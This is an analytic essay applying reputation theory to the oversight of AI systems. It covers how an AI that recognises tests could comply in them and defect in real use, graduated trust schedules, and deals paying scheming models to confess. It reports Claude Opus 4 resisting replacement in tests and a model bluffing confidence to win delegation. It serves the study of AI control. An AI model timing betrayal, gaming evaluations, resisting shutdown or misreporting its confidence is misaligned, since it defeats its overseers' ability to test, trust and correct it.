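Real systems are likely to recognise some situations and not others. Kovařík and colleagues analyse an AI that, in each task, either sees conclusive evidence of whether the task is a test or real work, or learns nothing. It can safely write insecure code whenever it is sure that the work is real, so it only has to decide what to do when it is unsure.

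If the AI expects enough conclusive signs in real use, it complies whenever it is unsure and waits for one. In the coding example, if the tests contain no giveaways, the AI does best by waiting when it can recognise at least one in 1,001 real tasks. An AI that recognises 1% of real tasks would pass all 1,000 tests and then write insecure code about 100 times, ten times as often as one that recognised none. More tests would not expose it, because it would comply in every one. The third proposition of Chen and colleagues does not apply, because the sign the AI waits for never appears in a test.

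The opposite problem arises when the AI can easily recognise tests but not real use. When it sees nothing suspicious, it can infer that the work is probably real, so it may write insecure code whenever it is unsure. Suppose it never gets conclusive evidence of real use but recognises all but one in 10,000 tests. It then has a 90% chance of passing 1,000 tests, but only a 37% chance of passing 10,000. Extra tests do help here, because the company needs just one that the AI fails to recognise.

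If the AI is looking for signs of real use, making tests more realistic is therefore more valuable than running more of them. A company could also copy those signs into its tests, so that the AI could no longer rely on them. But even realistic tests cannot expose harm that the company would fail to notice. Kovařík and colleagues add a third action to the model, in which the AI pursues its own aims as far as it can without risk of detection. A misaligned AI always prefers this to real compliance, and a company that cannot tell the two apart learns nothing from seeing either.

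Even a system that does not plan can behave differently when someone is testing it. Kovařík and colleagues recall that Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to reduce emissions during official tests. In another of their examples, researchers tried to limit the reproduction rate of evolving digital organisms by measuring it in test episodes. The organisms evolved to reproduce slowly in those episodes and quickly everywhere else.

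Models' ability to recognize tests is already a practical concern. OpenAI's system card for its model GPT-6.2 Astra, which the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November 2026, reported more signs that the model knew when it was being evaluated. Such signs do not establish that a model would behave worse in real use. Kovařík and colleagues describe how an earlier model, Claude 3.7, considered giving wrong answers on purpose, decided that it was probably facing a test of its ethics, and answered correctly. Its correct answers are weak evidence of what it would have done if it had believed the situation was real.

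### Who audits the auditors

The audit formula assumes that an auditor reports what she finds, but an auditor whose client can replace her may have good reason to keep quiet. If she reported only one in five of the violations she found, the agency would have to audit five times as often to deter the AI, which means 5% of the time at δ = 0.99 and 56% at δ = 0.9.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested this in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Industrial plants in Gujarat, India, normally chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution. The auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, though true emissions were typically higher.

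For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. Later they also paid auditors for accuracy. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution. The researchers made several changes together, so we can't tell from the experiment how much each contributed. A capable AI might disguise its work more cleverly than a factory can disguise its emissions, so honest auditors may achieve less with AI.

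The White House said that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic would each hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 "to monitor model safety" (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, Reuters in The Jerusalem Post, December 2026). Each company also aims to have an independent committee of its board review compliance by the end of January 2027. The commitments are voluntary, and Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

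The auditors' task is narrower than the White House's phrase suggests. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises the accord that the companies signed in September and are now carrying out. Under it, each company sets up controls to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, including whether models gain access to computer systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks the controls, and the outside auditor then assesses whether the controls are working.

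An auditor of this kind examines the company's monitoring rather than looking for exploitation in a sample of the AI's work. She can still strengthen deterrence if her findings lead the company to fix monitoring that misses violations, because the fix raises *q* in every period. But if she confirms that the controls work as designed, and the design misses some form of exploitation, the AI's incentives do not change. Her reports go to the board committee, so an official at an agency that uses the model may learn little from them unless the company shares them.

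Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord also does not specify what qualifications an auditor needs, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm might assess controls it had helped to design, or agree to leave the largest risks out of its review. Desai runs a company that sells such assessments and would probably benefit from stricter requirements. In *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), an auditor with a similar interest argues that rules would stop careless competitors from undercutting those who do the job properly.

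The objection may be sound despite their interest. If companies choose their auditors and customers cannot judge the quality of an audit, a lenient auditor can offer the same certificate at a lower price. An auditor who expects to work for many years might stay strict to protect her reputation, but only if someone eventually finds out which audits were poor. The repeated measurements in Gujarat provided that information.

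## Binding commitments by the overseeing institution

An official who answers only for her own term delegates whenever she expects the AI to comply at least half the time. A patient AI can exploit this by complying only slightly more often than that. Her agency, however, will probably deal with the AI for much longer. If the agency can hold its officials to a stricter rule, it becomes a long-lived player itself, and the AI has to adapt to the rule. The agency can also make promises to the AI that a departing official could not credibly make.

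### A stricter standard for delegation

Suppose the agency forbids officials to delegate unless they expect the AI to comply at least 90% of the time. The AI's best public rule is then to comply 90% of the time instead of 50%. This lowers its payoff from 2.5 to 2.1 and raises the overseer's from 1.5 to 2.7. More generally, if the AI exactly meets a standard of *c*, it earns 3 − *c* and the overseer earns 3*c*.

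The AI also earns trust more slowly under a stricter standard. An overseer who already expects compliance 89% of the time learns little from seeing it, so the AI's reputation rises by only about an eighth instead of doubling. The table assumes that overseers start with a 1% prior that the AI always complies. The last column extends Li and Pei's minimum frequency of compliance for a very patient AI.

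| Standard for delegation | AI's best payoff | Overseer's payoff | Maximum restrictions of a compliant AI | AI's secure payoff at δ = 0.99 | Minimum frequency of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.50 | 1.50 | 6 | 1.88 | 33% |
| 75% | 2.25 | 2.25 | 16 | 1.70 | 60% |
| 90% | 2.10 | 2.70 | 43 | 1.30 | 82% |
| 99% | 2.01 | 2.97 | 458 | 1.00 | 98% |

If the agency sets the standard at 99%, the AI's reputation no longer guarantees it more than it could earn by always exploiting, unless the AI is much more patient. The agency might then spend years restricting an AI that would have served it well. A 90% standard gives the agency most of the benefit with a much shorter wait.

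### Holding officials to the standard

An official who expects compliance with probability *p* gains 2*p* − 1 by delegating instead of restricting. If she expects compliance 80% of the time, obeying the rule and restricting lowers her payoff from 2.4 to 1.8. Every official whose estimate is between 50% and 90% would like an exception, and the temptation is strongest just below the 90% standard.

A reward for restricting, as in Li and Pei's example, would remove this temptation if it were worth 0.8 to an official. The agency would need to observe only her decision, not her beliefs. But it would have to know her interests precisely, because if delegation mattered to her only four-fifths as much as the agency assumed, she would have no reason to delegate even if she were certain of compliance.

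Alternatively, the agency could check whether officials follow the rule. It cannot see what an official expected, only the evidence she had and, with good audits, how often the AI complied after she delegated. Ten delegations are too few to judge her by. If she delegated when the chance of compliance was exactly 90%, she would still see two or more breaches about 26% of the time. If the chance was 70%, she would see at most one breach about 15% of the time. The agency would have to combine results from many officials or replace their judgement with a test based on the record, such as a fixed number of audited periods without a breach.

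The agency's leaders may also want to relax the rule. If the AI complies 80% of the time and the agency keeps restricting it, the agency loses 0.6 per period in the hope of gaining 0.3 per period once the AI meets the standard. At δ = 0.99, the agency can gain by holding out for up to 40 periods if the AI then gives in. An equally patient AI can gain by holding out for only up to five periods, because restriction lowers its payoff from 2.2 to 0.2 and it would gain only 0.1 per period if the agency relented. The agency is therefore in the stronger position, unless the AI expects a new agency head to abandon the rule.

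### Raising the stakes slowly

An agency can also limit how much it entrusts to an AI at first. The economist Joel Watson analysed this approach in papers from 1999 and 2002, in which two partners are unsure of each other's intentions and start with small stakes. *Screening for Mr. Good Bob* (Kreps, 2018) simplifies the problem by making only one side uncertain. In it, Alice announces in advance how much she will entrust to Bob in each period and ends the relationship if he ever treats her badly.

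In Kreps's model, with an agency as Alice and an AI as Bob, the agency gains 1 from each period of honest work at full scale and loses *A* if the AI betrays it. A hostile AI gains *B* from a betrayal but loses 1 in each period of honest work. At a smaller scale, all of these payoffs shrink in proportion. If the AI waits one period before betraying the agency, it must do honest work now, but it can then betray the agency at a larger scale. It prefers to act at once if the stakes grow each period by a factor of less than

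(*B* + 1)/(δ*B*).

The table shows the fastest growth at which the AI has no reason to wait.

| Hostile AI's gain from betrayal (*B*) | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 48% per period | 35% per period |
| 10 | 22% | 11% |
| 100 | 12% | 2% |
| Extremely large | 11% | 1% |

If the agency raises the stakes by 5% per period, any hostile AI with δ = 0.9 betrays it in the first period, when little is at risk. At δ = 0.99, an AI with *B* = 10 still betrays it immediately, but one with *B* = 100 works honestly until the stakes reach their maximum. An agency that starts at 1% of full scale would have to spread the increase to full scale over 44 periods at δ = 0.9, and 459 at δ = 0.99, to expose even the most strongly tempted AI early.

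An AI that benefits from honest work, like the one in the worked example, is even more willing to wait than a hostile one. If it gains 1 from each period of honest work and *B* is 20, at δ = 0.9 it acts early only if the stakes grow by less than about 6% per period. The limit for a hostile AI with the same *B* is 17%.

Early exposure is sometimes worse for the agency. Kreps shows that Alice prefers early exposure when a betrayal hurts her more than it benefits Bob. When Bob gains more than she loses, she does better by giving him just enough reason to wait, because she then gets several periods of good work before her loss. The next table shows the agency's best schedule if it knows how much a hostile AI would gain, with δ = 0.9, *A* = 7 and an even chance that the AI is hostile.

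| Hostile AI's gain (*B*) | Starting scale | Periods before full scale | When a hostile AI acts | Agency's expected total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21% | 4 | First period | 3.2 |
| 7 | 30% | 5 | Either time | 2.9 |
| 25 | 36% | 7 | At full scale | 3.6 |

If the agency started at full scale, its expected payoff would be only 1.5. In the last row, though, the agency accepts a betrayal at full scale because it would lose no more than 7. An agency that feared losing control permanently would want to expose a treacherous AI early and therefore have to raise the stakes very slowly.

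A schedule is harder to design when there are several kinds of hostile AI. If 70% of hostile AIs have *B* = 3 and the rest have *B* = 25, the best schedule starts at 30% and reaches full scale after five periods. The less tempted kind betrays in the first period, and the other waits until full scale. The agency's expected payoff is 3.1, less than if it faced either kind alone. Kreps points out that Watson's model has only one kind of hostile partner, which betrays either at the start or at full scale. With more kinds, some betrayals may also come in between, so an AI that passes the first stage may still be hostile.

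### Why a slow schedule is hard to keep

With *B* = 3, a hostile AI acts in the first period, so honest work in that period shows that the AI is not hostile. The agency would then like to skip the rest of the schedule and go straight to full scale, which would be worth 10 to it, compared with about 8.6 if it continued as planned. But a hostile AI that foresaw this would wait one period and betray the agency at full scale, and the agency would lose 7 instead of about 1.5.

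Kreps notes that a binding contract does not solve the problem, because after a good start both sides would want to cancel it. He suggests that an employer who hires many people might keep to the schedule to protect its reputation with later employees. An agency that expects to supervise many models has a similar reason to keep to its schedule, but its current head may not if she will leave before the next model arrives.

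Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character and values the company wants Claude models to have, includes a commitment to expand their autonomy as trust increases, but sets no timetable or measure of trust. Leaving these open lets Anthropic respond to new evidence, but a hostile model could not rule out a sudden large increase in freedom and might wait for one.

Besides using incentives, Anthropic wants Claude to value safety for its own sake, even if Claude rejects the company's reasons for it. In reputation theory's terms, the company is trying to create a commitment type, while also limiting the model's freedom in case the attempt has failed.

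Kreps's calculations assume that the stakes can grow smoothly, which may not be possible with AI. An agent that can only propose software changes has almost no opportunity to seize control of a system, but allowing it to install them may create a large opportunity. If a single step increases the opportunity several times over, a patient hostile AI will wait for that step, however slowly the stakes grew before it.

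### Paying an AI to reveal its aims

Some partners behave badly only because they want to be left alone. Kreps shows that Alice can often screen out such partners by asking whether Bob wants the work and respecting his answer. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic tested a related idea with Claude 3 Opus. They let the model object to tasks it did not want to do, to see whether it would then stop lying to the experimenters. In one version, they also offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes of its choice.

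Claude accepted the deal more than 75% of the time, and the researchers did donate $4,000. But offering money changed its behaviour no more than offering to take its objections directly to Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare. For this model, being able to object may have mattered more than payment. We can learn little from the experiment about a model that hides an ambition to seize power, since such a model would give up much more by speaking openly.

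Redwood Research designed its proposed deal for a model of that kind. The developer donates money to a foundation, which reserves it for the model's interests. In return, the model might reveal how it can hide its reasoning, stop sabotaging safety research, or report security flaws and the signals that copies of it use to collude. Once people have confirmed part of the model's cooperation, the foundation lets it direct some of the money to any purpose that isn't harmful. The foundation invests most of the rest until society is stable and investigators have better tools for examining the model's past behaviour.

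Since the model could not enforce a contract itself, the foundation's trustees would represent it. Redwood Research expects that binding them legally to this role will be difficult, so it also recommends choosing people who care about the role. The model would then mainly have to trust the foundation instead of the developer, which has more to gain by keeping the money.

A payment after the end of service could also deter an AI from exploiting its overseer in a known last period, when reputation no longer can. If the AI expects a later investigation to catch exploitation half the time, thinks there is an 80% chance that the foundation will pay, and values a reward at the payment date half as much as the same reward now, the payment must be worth at least 5 to it to offset the gain of 1 from exploiting.

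A model that is hiding its aims would also compare the payment with its chance of taking control. The payment must be worth at least this share of the value of control:

chance of taking control / (chance of payment × weight on the payment date).

For a model with a 1% chance of taking control, a 50% chance of payment and a weight of 50%, the required share is 4%. It rises to 40% if the chance of taking control is 10%, and at 30% no payment smaller than control itself would be enough. Redwood Research therefore concentrates on early models, which are unlikely to succeed in taking control. The calculation ignores other losses the model would suffer by confessing. Peter Salib told Transformer that developers might respond to a confession by modifying the model or withholding it from use, which could leave the model worse off even if they honoured the deal.

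The AI may also break its word. People can immediately check a security flaw it reports, but they may not find out for years whether it stopped sabotaging research. It could confess to an old scheme, collect part of the payment and continue with another scheme. Redwood Research hopes that deferred payment would discourage this by giving the AI a stake in a future that humans control. Investigators would still need records of the AI's work and tools that could detect what it had hidden. Until they had both, developers would be relying on work they could not verify, and that work could do far more damage than a wasted payment.

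It is also unclear whether a deal a model accepted in one conversation would bind it in others, even if the developer trained it on documents about the agreement.

### How an AI could believe the offer

Developers regularly test models in invented scenarios, so a model that receives a generous offer in exchange for confessing may reasonably treat the offer as another test. A larger offer might not help, because an implausibly generous one looks even more like a trick.

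In Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, Lukas Finnveden proposes that developers never deceive models about deals and avoid tests that closely resemble genuine offers. Developers could still use false scenarios for other purposes, such as checking whether a model would seize an opportunity to escape.

Finnveden also suggests that the developer choose a particular string of text and promise always to tell the truth when it appears in a model's instructions. The developer would filter the string out of messages from ordinary users. For example, a model might see one real offer for every nine false ones. If every real offer includes the string and only 1% of false ones do, seeing the string raises the model's probability that an offer is real from 10% to 92%.

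The model would still have to believe the developer follows this policy. Finnveden considers replacing the string with a cryptographic key, but knows of no way for a language model to check one without external tools, which the developer could also tamper with. A developer that broke its promise about the string would damage its credibility only if later models found out, for example because employees or outside observers publicised the deception.

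Finnveden's remaining proposal is to compensate an AI that harms its own interests by helping people, especially if those people had deceived it. If an offer in an experiment was false, the developer would later try to compensate the AI for its losses. A model that trusted this promise could treat every offer as real. The developer would have to keep the relevant records and eventually work out what the model had wanted.

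In *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs*, Nardo (2025) is less confident in institutions and expects most of the credibility to come from particular people known for keeping promises, because an AI may doubt that courts would decide an unfamiliar case in its favour. These people would resemble commitment types, and their conduct over many years would be harder to fake than a new contract. One commenter suggests that an escrow agent hold the money so that the people who judge whether the AI has earned it are not tempted to keep it. The developer would then have to set the money aside up front.

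Another commenter objects that the AI could not tell whether the developer had really signed the contract. Nardo replies that an AI with wide access to the internet would be harder to fool than one that sees only filtered text, since the developer would have to simulate much more of the world. But wide access also makes an AI harder to monitor. Nardo does not recommend loosening controls to make deals more credible, because safety and usefulness matter more in deciding how strict the controls should be.

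Redwood Research recommends immediate compensation in some deals, which would avoid some of these difficulties. An AI that reports a flaw and receives computing time for a harmless project in the same session does not need to trust a foundation for decades. Immediate compensation is less likely to appeal to an AI whose aims concern the distant future.

### Keeping the weights of retired models

A deferred reward is of little use to an AI that cares about its own future if the developer deletes that AI first. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) addresses part of this problem by promising to preserve the weights of every publicly released model, and of those the company uses extensively internally, for at least as long as Anthropic exists. The company also said it would interview models before retiring them and record their preferences, but did not promise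 to act on them.

Anthropic gave safety as one of its reasons for preserving model weights. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it faced replacement, and resorted to harmful actions when it had no other option. It resisted most strongly when the replacement did not share its values. Preserving the weights does not remove the objection to such a replacement, because a model with different values still takes over the work.

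In 2026 Anthropic went further for one model, Claude Opus 3. According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the company retired the model on 5 January but kept it available to paying users and, on request, to developers. It also gave the model a newsletter for its essays, after the model asked for a way to share its reflections. Anthropic did not commit to doing the same for every model.

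Whether preservation lengthens a model's horizon depends on its chance of returning to service. Take an AI with δ = 0.99 that earns 2 per period by complying and faces a 10% risk of replacement after each period. While in storage it earns nothing, but in each period it has a probability *r* of returning. If *V* is the value of being in service and *W* the value of being in storage, then

*V* = 2 + δ(0.9*V* + 0.1*W*) and *W* = δ[*rV* + (1 − *r*)*W*].

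The AI might instead try to take control, which would be worth 11 per period. The table gives the minimum chance of success that makes an attempt worthwhile, first if a failed attempt rules out the AI's return and then if the company would still treat the AI like any other stored model after a failed attempt.

| Chance of return per period in storage | Total value of complying | Chance of success needed if failure rules out return | Chance needed if failure does not affect return |
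|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| 0.1% | 20 | 1.8% | 1.7% |
| 1% | 33 | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| 10% | 105 | 9.5% | 1.0% |

Preservation therefore gives a model more reason to comply only if good conduct makes its return more likely. If the company would bring a model back however it had behaved, the model loses less from a failed attempt to defect, so trying becomes slightly more attractive. Anthropic's promise to store weights does not depend on conduct, but the company has not promised to return stored models to service, so *r* may be very small for most of them.

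Storage may be enough for a model that values the existence of its weights in itself, but storage alone adds little for one that cares about its current work or the state of the world. In *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, Starlight (2026) reports that older Claude models show a strong aversion to retirement and newer ones show much less. On its face, this means that a promise of preservation would affect the newer models' behaviour less. Starlight, who opposes the retirements, suspects that the newer models have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with Anthropic. If so, their answers may not show what they would want in other circumstances.

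In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's promise to preserve model weights ends if the company does, and suggests arranging for someone else to take over the weights. Otherwise, a model that values its own preservation has a stake in Anthropic's survival. That stake could bias its advice when the company's interests conflict with the public's.

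Longer service would extend a model's horizon more directly. In late November 2026, Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, a list of retirement dates for developers, showed that the company would not retire Claude Fable 5.2 before 9 November 2027. That left the model more than 11 months, whereas Google's Gemini 4 Argon will have spent only nine weeks in general service. Anthropic also gives customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a model, but a strategic model that learned of the notice would know which period was its last.

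### The price of being bound

A rule that works well for the agency in ordinary periods can be harmful in an emergency. Suppose attackers are exploiting a software flaw, and the delay from requiring approval lowers the overseer's payoff by 1. If she expects compliance 80% of the time, following the 90% rule lowers her payoff by 1.6 compared with delegating, instead of the usual 0.6. The agency could allow exceptions for emergencies, but an AI that wanted more freedom would then have a reason to exaggerate threats or leave flaws unrepaired. Someone who does not rely on the AI's reports would therefore have to decide when an exception applied.

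Paying for evidence of misconduct can also encourage misconduct. Transformer gives the example of a developer that offers $5,000 for each piece of evidence that a model has schemed. A model might then scheme, avoid detection and keep the evidence to sell. The developer could pay only for evidence of acts committed before it announced the offer, but models would then have no reason to report later ones.

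If an institution offers deals to misaligned models that come forward, some models may falsely claim to be misaligned. Redwood Research warns that a model may have read about such deals in its training data and ask for one for no particular reason. Suppose 2% of models are scheming and all of them accept a deal, while 10% of the others falsely claim to be scheming. Only 17% of the models that come forward are real schemers. If investigators accept all the genuine evidence and mistakenly accept 5% of the false claims, 80% of the models that receive payment are real schemers. Redwood Research favours paying only models that are really scheming and able to help, but sees a possible case for including others to set a good precedent.

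Some critics object to bargaining with hostile AIs at all. A commenter on Nardo's proposal argues that researchers and public figures who feel obliged to an AI would give it another way to manipulate society. He also fears that researchers would start negotiating on their own. Neither they nor any single company could credibly promise resources that belong to the public, and he doubts that any major government would accept the arrangement.

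Safeguards against harmful payments make the promise less certain. Under Redwood Research's proposal, trustees could refuse to fund anything harmful, and omitting this condition would probably be reckless. But if a model expected the trustees to misuse this power in one case out of four, the payment would have to be a third larger to be equally attractive. The foundation could reduce this doubt by defining harmful uses in advance, but it would then have to pay for any dangerous use the definition missed.

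## How people and language models play repeated trust games

Reputation theory assumes that overseers update their beliefs correctly and that a strategic AI plans for its whole time in service. Economists have tested such assumptions on people since the 1980s, and in 2026 several researchers published similar experiments with language models.

### One borrower and eight lenders

*Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model* (Camerer and Weigelt, 1988) reports the classic laboratory experiment. One borrower meets eight lenders in turn. Each lender sees how the borrower treated the earlier ones and decides whether to make a loan, which the borrower then repays or defaults on. Most borrowers earn more by defaulting, but the experimenters made a small share of them "honest" by paying them more for repaying.

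| | Lender | Ordinary borrower | Honest borrower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender refuses | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Borrower repays | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Borrower defaults | −100 | 150 | 0 |

The lenders are short-lived players with a full record of past play, so they are closer to successive overseers of an AI than are the officials in the staff-rotation experiment, who learned nothing about a firm's past.

A lender does better by lending only if the chance of repayment is at least 79%. An ordinary borrower would default if there were only one period, but over eight periods he can gain by repaying at first, much as an ordinary chain store gains by fighting early entrants. The table shows the equilibrium for a borrower who has repaid every loan so far, assuming one borrower in three is honest.

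| Period | Chance that the borrower is honest | Chance that an ordinary borrower repays |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 33% | 100% |
| 4 | 33% | 81% |
| 5 | 38% | 65% |
| 6 | 49% | 58% |
| 7 | 62% | 44% |
| 8 | 79% | 0% |

From the fifth period on, lenders are indifferent and lend 64% of the time. If one refuses, later lenders get no new evidence, so they refuse too.

After many repetitions of the eight-period game, people played roughly as the theory predicts. Borrowers usually repaid early loans and defaulted more often towards the end. But they kept repaying for longer, and repaid more often, than predicted. Camerer and Weigelt found that this behavior would fit the theory if lenders believed there was a 17% chance that a borrower preferred to repay, on top of the chance the experimenters had announced. They called this added belief a "homemade" prior.

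If 17% of the ordinary borrowers in the example also preferred to repay, the chance of meeting an honest borrower would rise from 33% to about 45%, and the first defaults would come in the fifth period instead of the fourth. A homemade prior can also determine whether trust starts. The first lender needs at least a 15% chance that the borrower is honest, so if the announced share were 10%, nobody would lend. If 17% of the rest also preferred to repay, the chance would be about 25% and lending would begin. An official may likewise bring her own expectations to a new AI, whatever its developer has told her.

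Strangely, if an ordinary borrower earned 200 from defaulting instead of 150, lenders in the later periods of this equilibrium would lend more often (74% of the time instead of 64%), and borrowers would repay as often as before. Each side has to randomise so that the other is indifferent between its options, so a change in the borrowers' payoffs changes what the lenders do.

People do not seem to behave as the theory predicts. Neral and Ochs (1992), in *The Sequential Equilibrium Theory of Reputation Building*, got much the same results as Camerer and Weigelt when they used the same payoffs. When they changed the borrowers' payoffs, behaviour changed systematically, but in the opposite direction to the one predicted. Homemade priors could not explain this discrepancy. The evidence therefore supports the general pattern of early trust and late betrayal better than it supports any exact prediction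 about how often an AI or its overseers will randomise.

People may reach this pattern without calculating an equilibrium. *A learning-based model of repeated games with incomplete information* (Chong, Camerer and Ho, 2005) analysed 28 experimental sessions in which one long-lived player faced a series of short-lived ones. In its model, many short-lived players learn from experience which choices pay, and a sophisticated long-lived player anticipates this and teaches them to trust him. The model fitted the data much better than standard equilibrium models. Most of the long-lived players were sophisticated, and the short-lived players became more sophisticated with experience, which an official who supervises only one AI in her career would not get.

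### What models do in the last round

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, in 51,906 trials. Most of the cooperation games lasted ten rounds. The prompt stated the number of rounds and listed every earlier move. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, each player earned 3 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 5 and the cooperator earned 0.

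Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first round and more than 54% of the time through the ninth, but never in the tenth. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated almost every time in the first round and 57% of the time in the last. OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano rarely cooperated in any round. People usually cooperate 10% to 20% of the time in the last round of such games.

Gemini 3 Pro's behavior resembles reputation building because the model cooperated while its opponent could still respond and stopped once the opponent no longer could. The Gemini 3 models' written reasoning also changed, from often mentioning trust and reputation through the ninth round to using words such as "defect" in the tenth.

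In the theory, though, a strategic player builds a reputation because others are unsure of its type, and it starts to defect at random before the end, as the ordinary borrower does. Gemini 3 Pro's opponents were simple programs with fixed rules. One of them, tit-for-tat, cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Cooperating with it for nine rounds and defecting in the tenth earns 32 points, compared with 30 for always cooperating and 14 for always defecting. A model that recognised this rule could choose the best plan without considering its reputation. It might also have recognised the game from textbooks and followed their advice to defect in the last round.

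Affonso suggests that Claude Opus 4.6 may value cooperation for its own sake, but notes that it may not be inclined to reason backwards from the last round. A third possibility is that it was copying its opponents. Over all rounds, it cooperated 93% of the time after an opponent had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after an opponent had defected. At these rates, it would cooperate 57% of the time in the last round if about 59% of its opponents had cooperated in the ninth. The drop in its cooperation from nearly 100% to 57% may therefore reflect the opponents it faced more than concern about the end of the game. Copying cannot explain why Gemini 3 Pro stopped cooperating, because some of its opponents cooperated in every round.

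The newest models in this study played each scripted opponent only once per game, so the estimates for single models are imprecise. The design also seems to matter. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (De Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026), models played 20 rounds against scripted partners. The researchers presented the game as a choice between two projects, gave each partner a reputation and a face that showed emotions, and asked the models to explain every decision.

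Claude 4.6 Sonnet always cooperated with generous partners in the last round, while GPT-5.2 always defected against them. Gemini 3 always cooperated in that round if the partner had a good reputation. If the partner had a bad reputation, Gemini 3 cooperated more often when the partner's face showed cooperative emotions. Gemini 3 Pro's complete defection in Affonso's games may therefore depend on how researchers present the game and its players.

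De Melo and colleagues also found that the three newer models cooperated 62% of the time with partners described as cooperative and 42% with those described as competitive. The partner's actual conduct mattered far more than this reputation. The models cooperated 91% of the time with generous partners and 18% with partners who followed an exploitative strategy. This would reassure an agency that used models as overseers, because a misleading description would influence the models less than the partner's record.

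Google and Anthropic have since released newer models, including Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2, which may not play the same way as earlier ones. In Affonso's comparison across generations, cooperation among OpenAI's small models fell from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's it rose from 8% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% for Gemini 3 Flash. An overseer who assumes that a new version will cooperate as much as the last one could trust it far too much or far too little.

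### Overstating confidence to win delegation

An AI can also exaggerate how likely it is to succeed so that users delegate more tasks to it. In the game that Arghal and colleagues analyse, the agent privately learns whether a task is easy or hard for it, then reports high or low confidence. It receives a fee whenever the user delegates the task to it. An honest agent always reports truthfully, while a strategic one chooses its reports only to maximise its fees.

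Honest reporting by every agent cannot be an equilibrium because, as with noisy records, the user's complete trust would remove the agent's reason to be honest. If strategic agents also told the truth, a report of high confidence would always mean an easy task, and the user would blame any failure on bad luck. A strategic agent could then report high confidence in a hard task, collect the fee and fail without seeming dishonest. The false report could even make it look more able, because able agents get more easy tasks.

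A strategic agent should bluff on every hard task if its reputation would survive a failure. Its patience matters if one failure would end the user's trust, because it then has to weigh today's fee against the later fees it might lose. Hard tasks in the experiment fail about 85% of the time, so in that case the agent should bluff every time if all its later fees together are worth less than about 1.2 times today's fee.

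A more patient agent should bluff on only some hard tasks, but further increases in patience do not reduce its bluffing. Instead, the user forgives failures more often, since even a small risk of losing her trust is enough to restrain a very patient agent.

Arghal and colleagues put a language model in the agent's role and told it the true chance of success for each task. They varied the user's beliefs and the weight on today's fee, which gave 100 combinations. The model reported high confidence on 98% of easy tasks and on 56% of hard ones, which it was more likely than not to fail according to the chances it had been given.

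The model's behaviour only partly matched the theory. Where the theory predicted bluffing on every hard task, the model bluffed on 72%. When one failure could end the user's trust, it bluffed about 12 percentage points more often once the weight on today's fee passed the predicted threshold. When its reputation was secure, it bluffed about 16 points more often past the same threshold, although the theory predicted that patience would make no difference in that case.

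The model's forecasts help explain its restraint. On average, it estimated a 68% chance that the user would delegate after a high report, when she was in fact certain to. When its next fee was guaranteed, it expected to receive less than half of that fee. It chose the report it had rated more profitable in 95% of cases. Its restraint therefore seems to come mostly from underestimating the user's trust. A model that learned how much its users trusted it might bluff more.

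The model also overstated its confidence when it had to judge real mathematics questions for itself. Outside the game, its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by about 10 percentage points, and the game's incentives doubled this gap. When it reported at least 90% confidence, it was right 87% of the time outside the game and 74% of the time in it.

Arghal and colleagues calculate that such reports would destroy 68% of what a trusting user could gain from delegation. A user who knew exactly how the model exaggerated could recover less than a third of this loss through scepticism, because she would know that many high reports were false but not which ones. Overseers therefore need better information, for example from audits.

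The user in these calculations is a mathematical rule that plays two rounds, and no successor inherits what she has learned.

### Patience as an instruction

The weight a language model gives to the future can depend on its prompt. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had agents based on Google's Gemini Pro play two economic games. In one, the agents bid for shares of a resource. In the other, they chose how much to produce, and higher total production reduced everyone's profit per unit.

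Agents prompted to consider only the current round settled on the single-round equilibrium. Agents prompted to maximise their total payoff over all rounds changed their actions slowly and cautiously, and the outcome depended on their first moves. When the prompt left out the time horizon, agents seemed to switch at random between short-term and long-term play, and the results were unstable.

The agents cooperated most clearly when the prompt included instructions for doing so. In the single-round equilibrium of the bidding game, each of two agents bids 0.5 and earns 0.5. If both bid 0.1 instead, they get the same shares and each earns 0.9. The prompt described this kind of saving and included instructions to signal with low bids, match a partner who cooperated and punish one who did not. With this prompt, the agents came close to the best joint outcome. This shows that they could carry out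 a cooperative plan, but not that a longer horizon would have led them to find one.

Yao and colleagues also fitted equations to the agents' choices and written reasoning. In these equations, the weight an agent gives to others' payoffs shrinks steadily as the last round approaches and falls almost to zero as soon as another agent breaks the cooperative pattern. Such a steady decline is closer to the lending game's equilibrium than a sudden drop in the last round would be.

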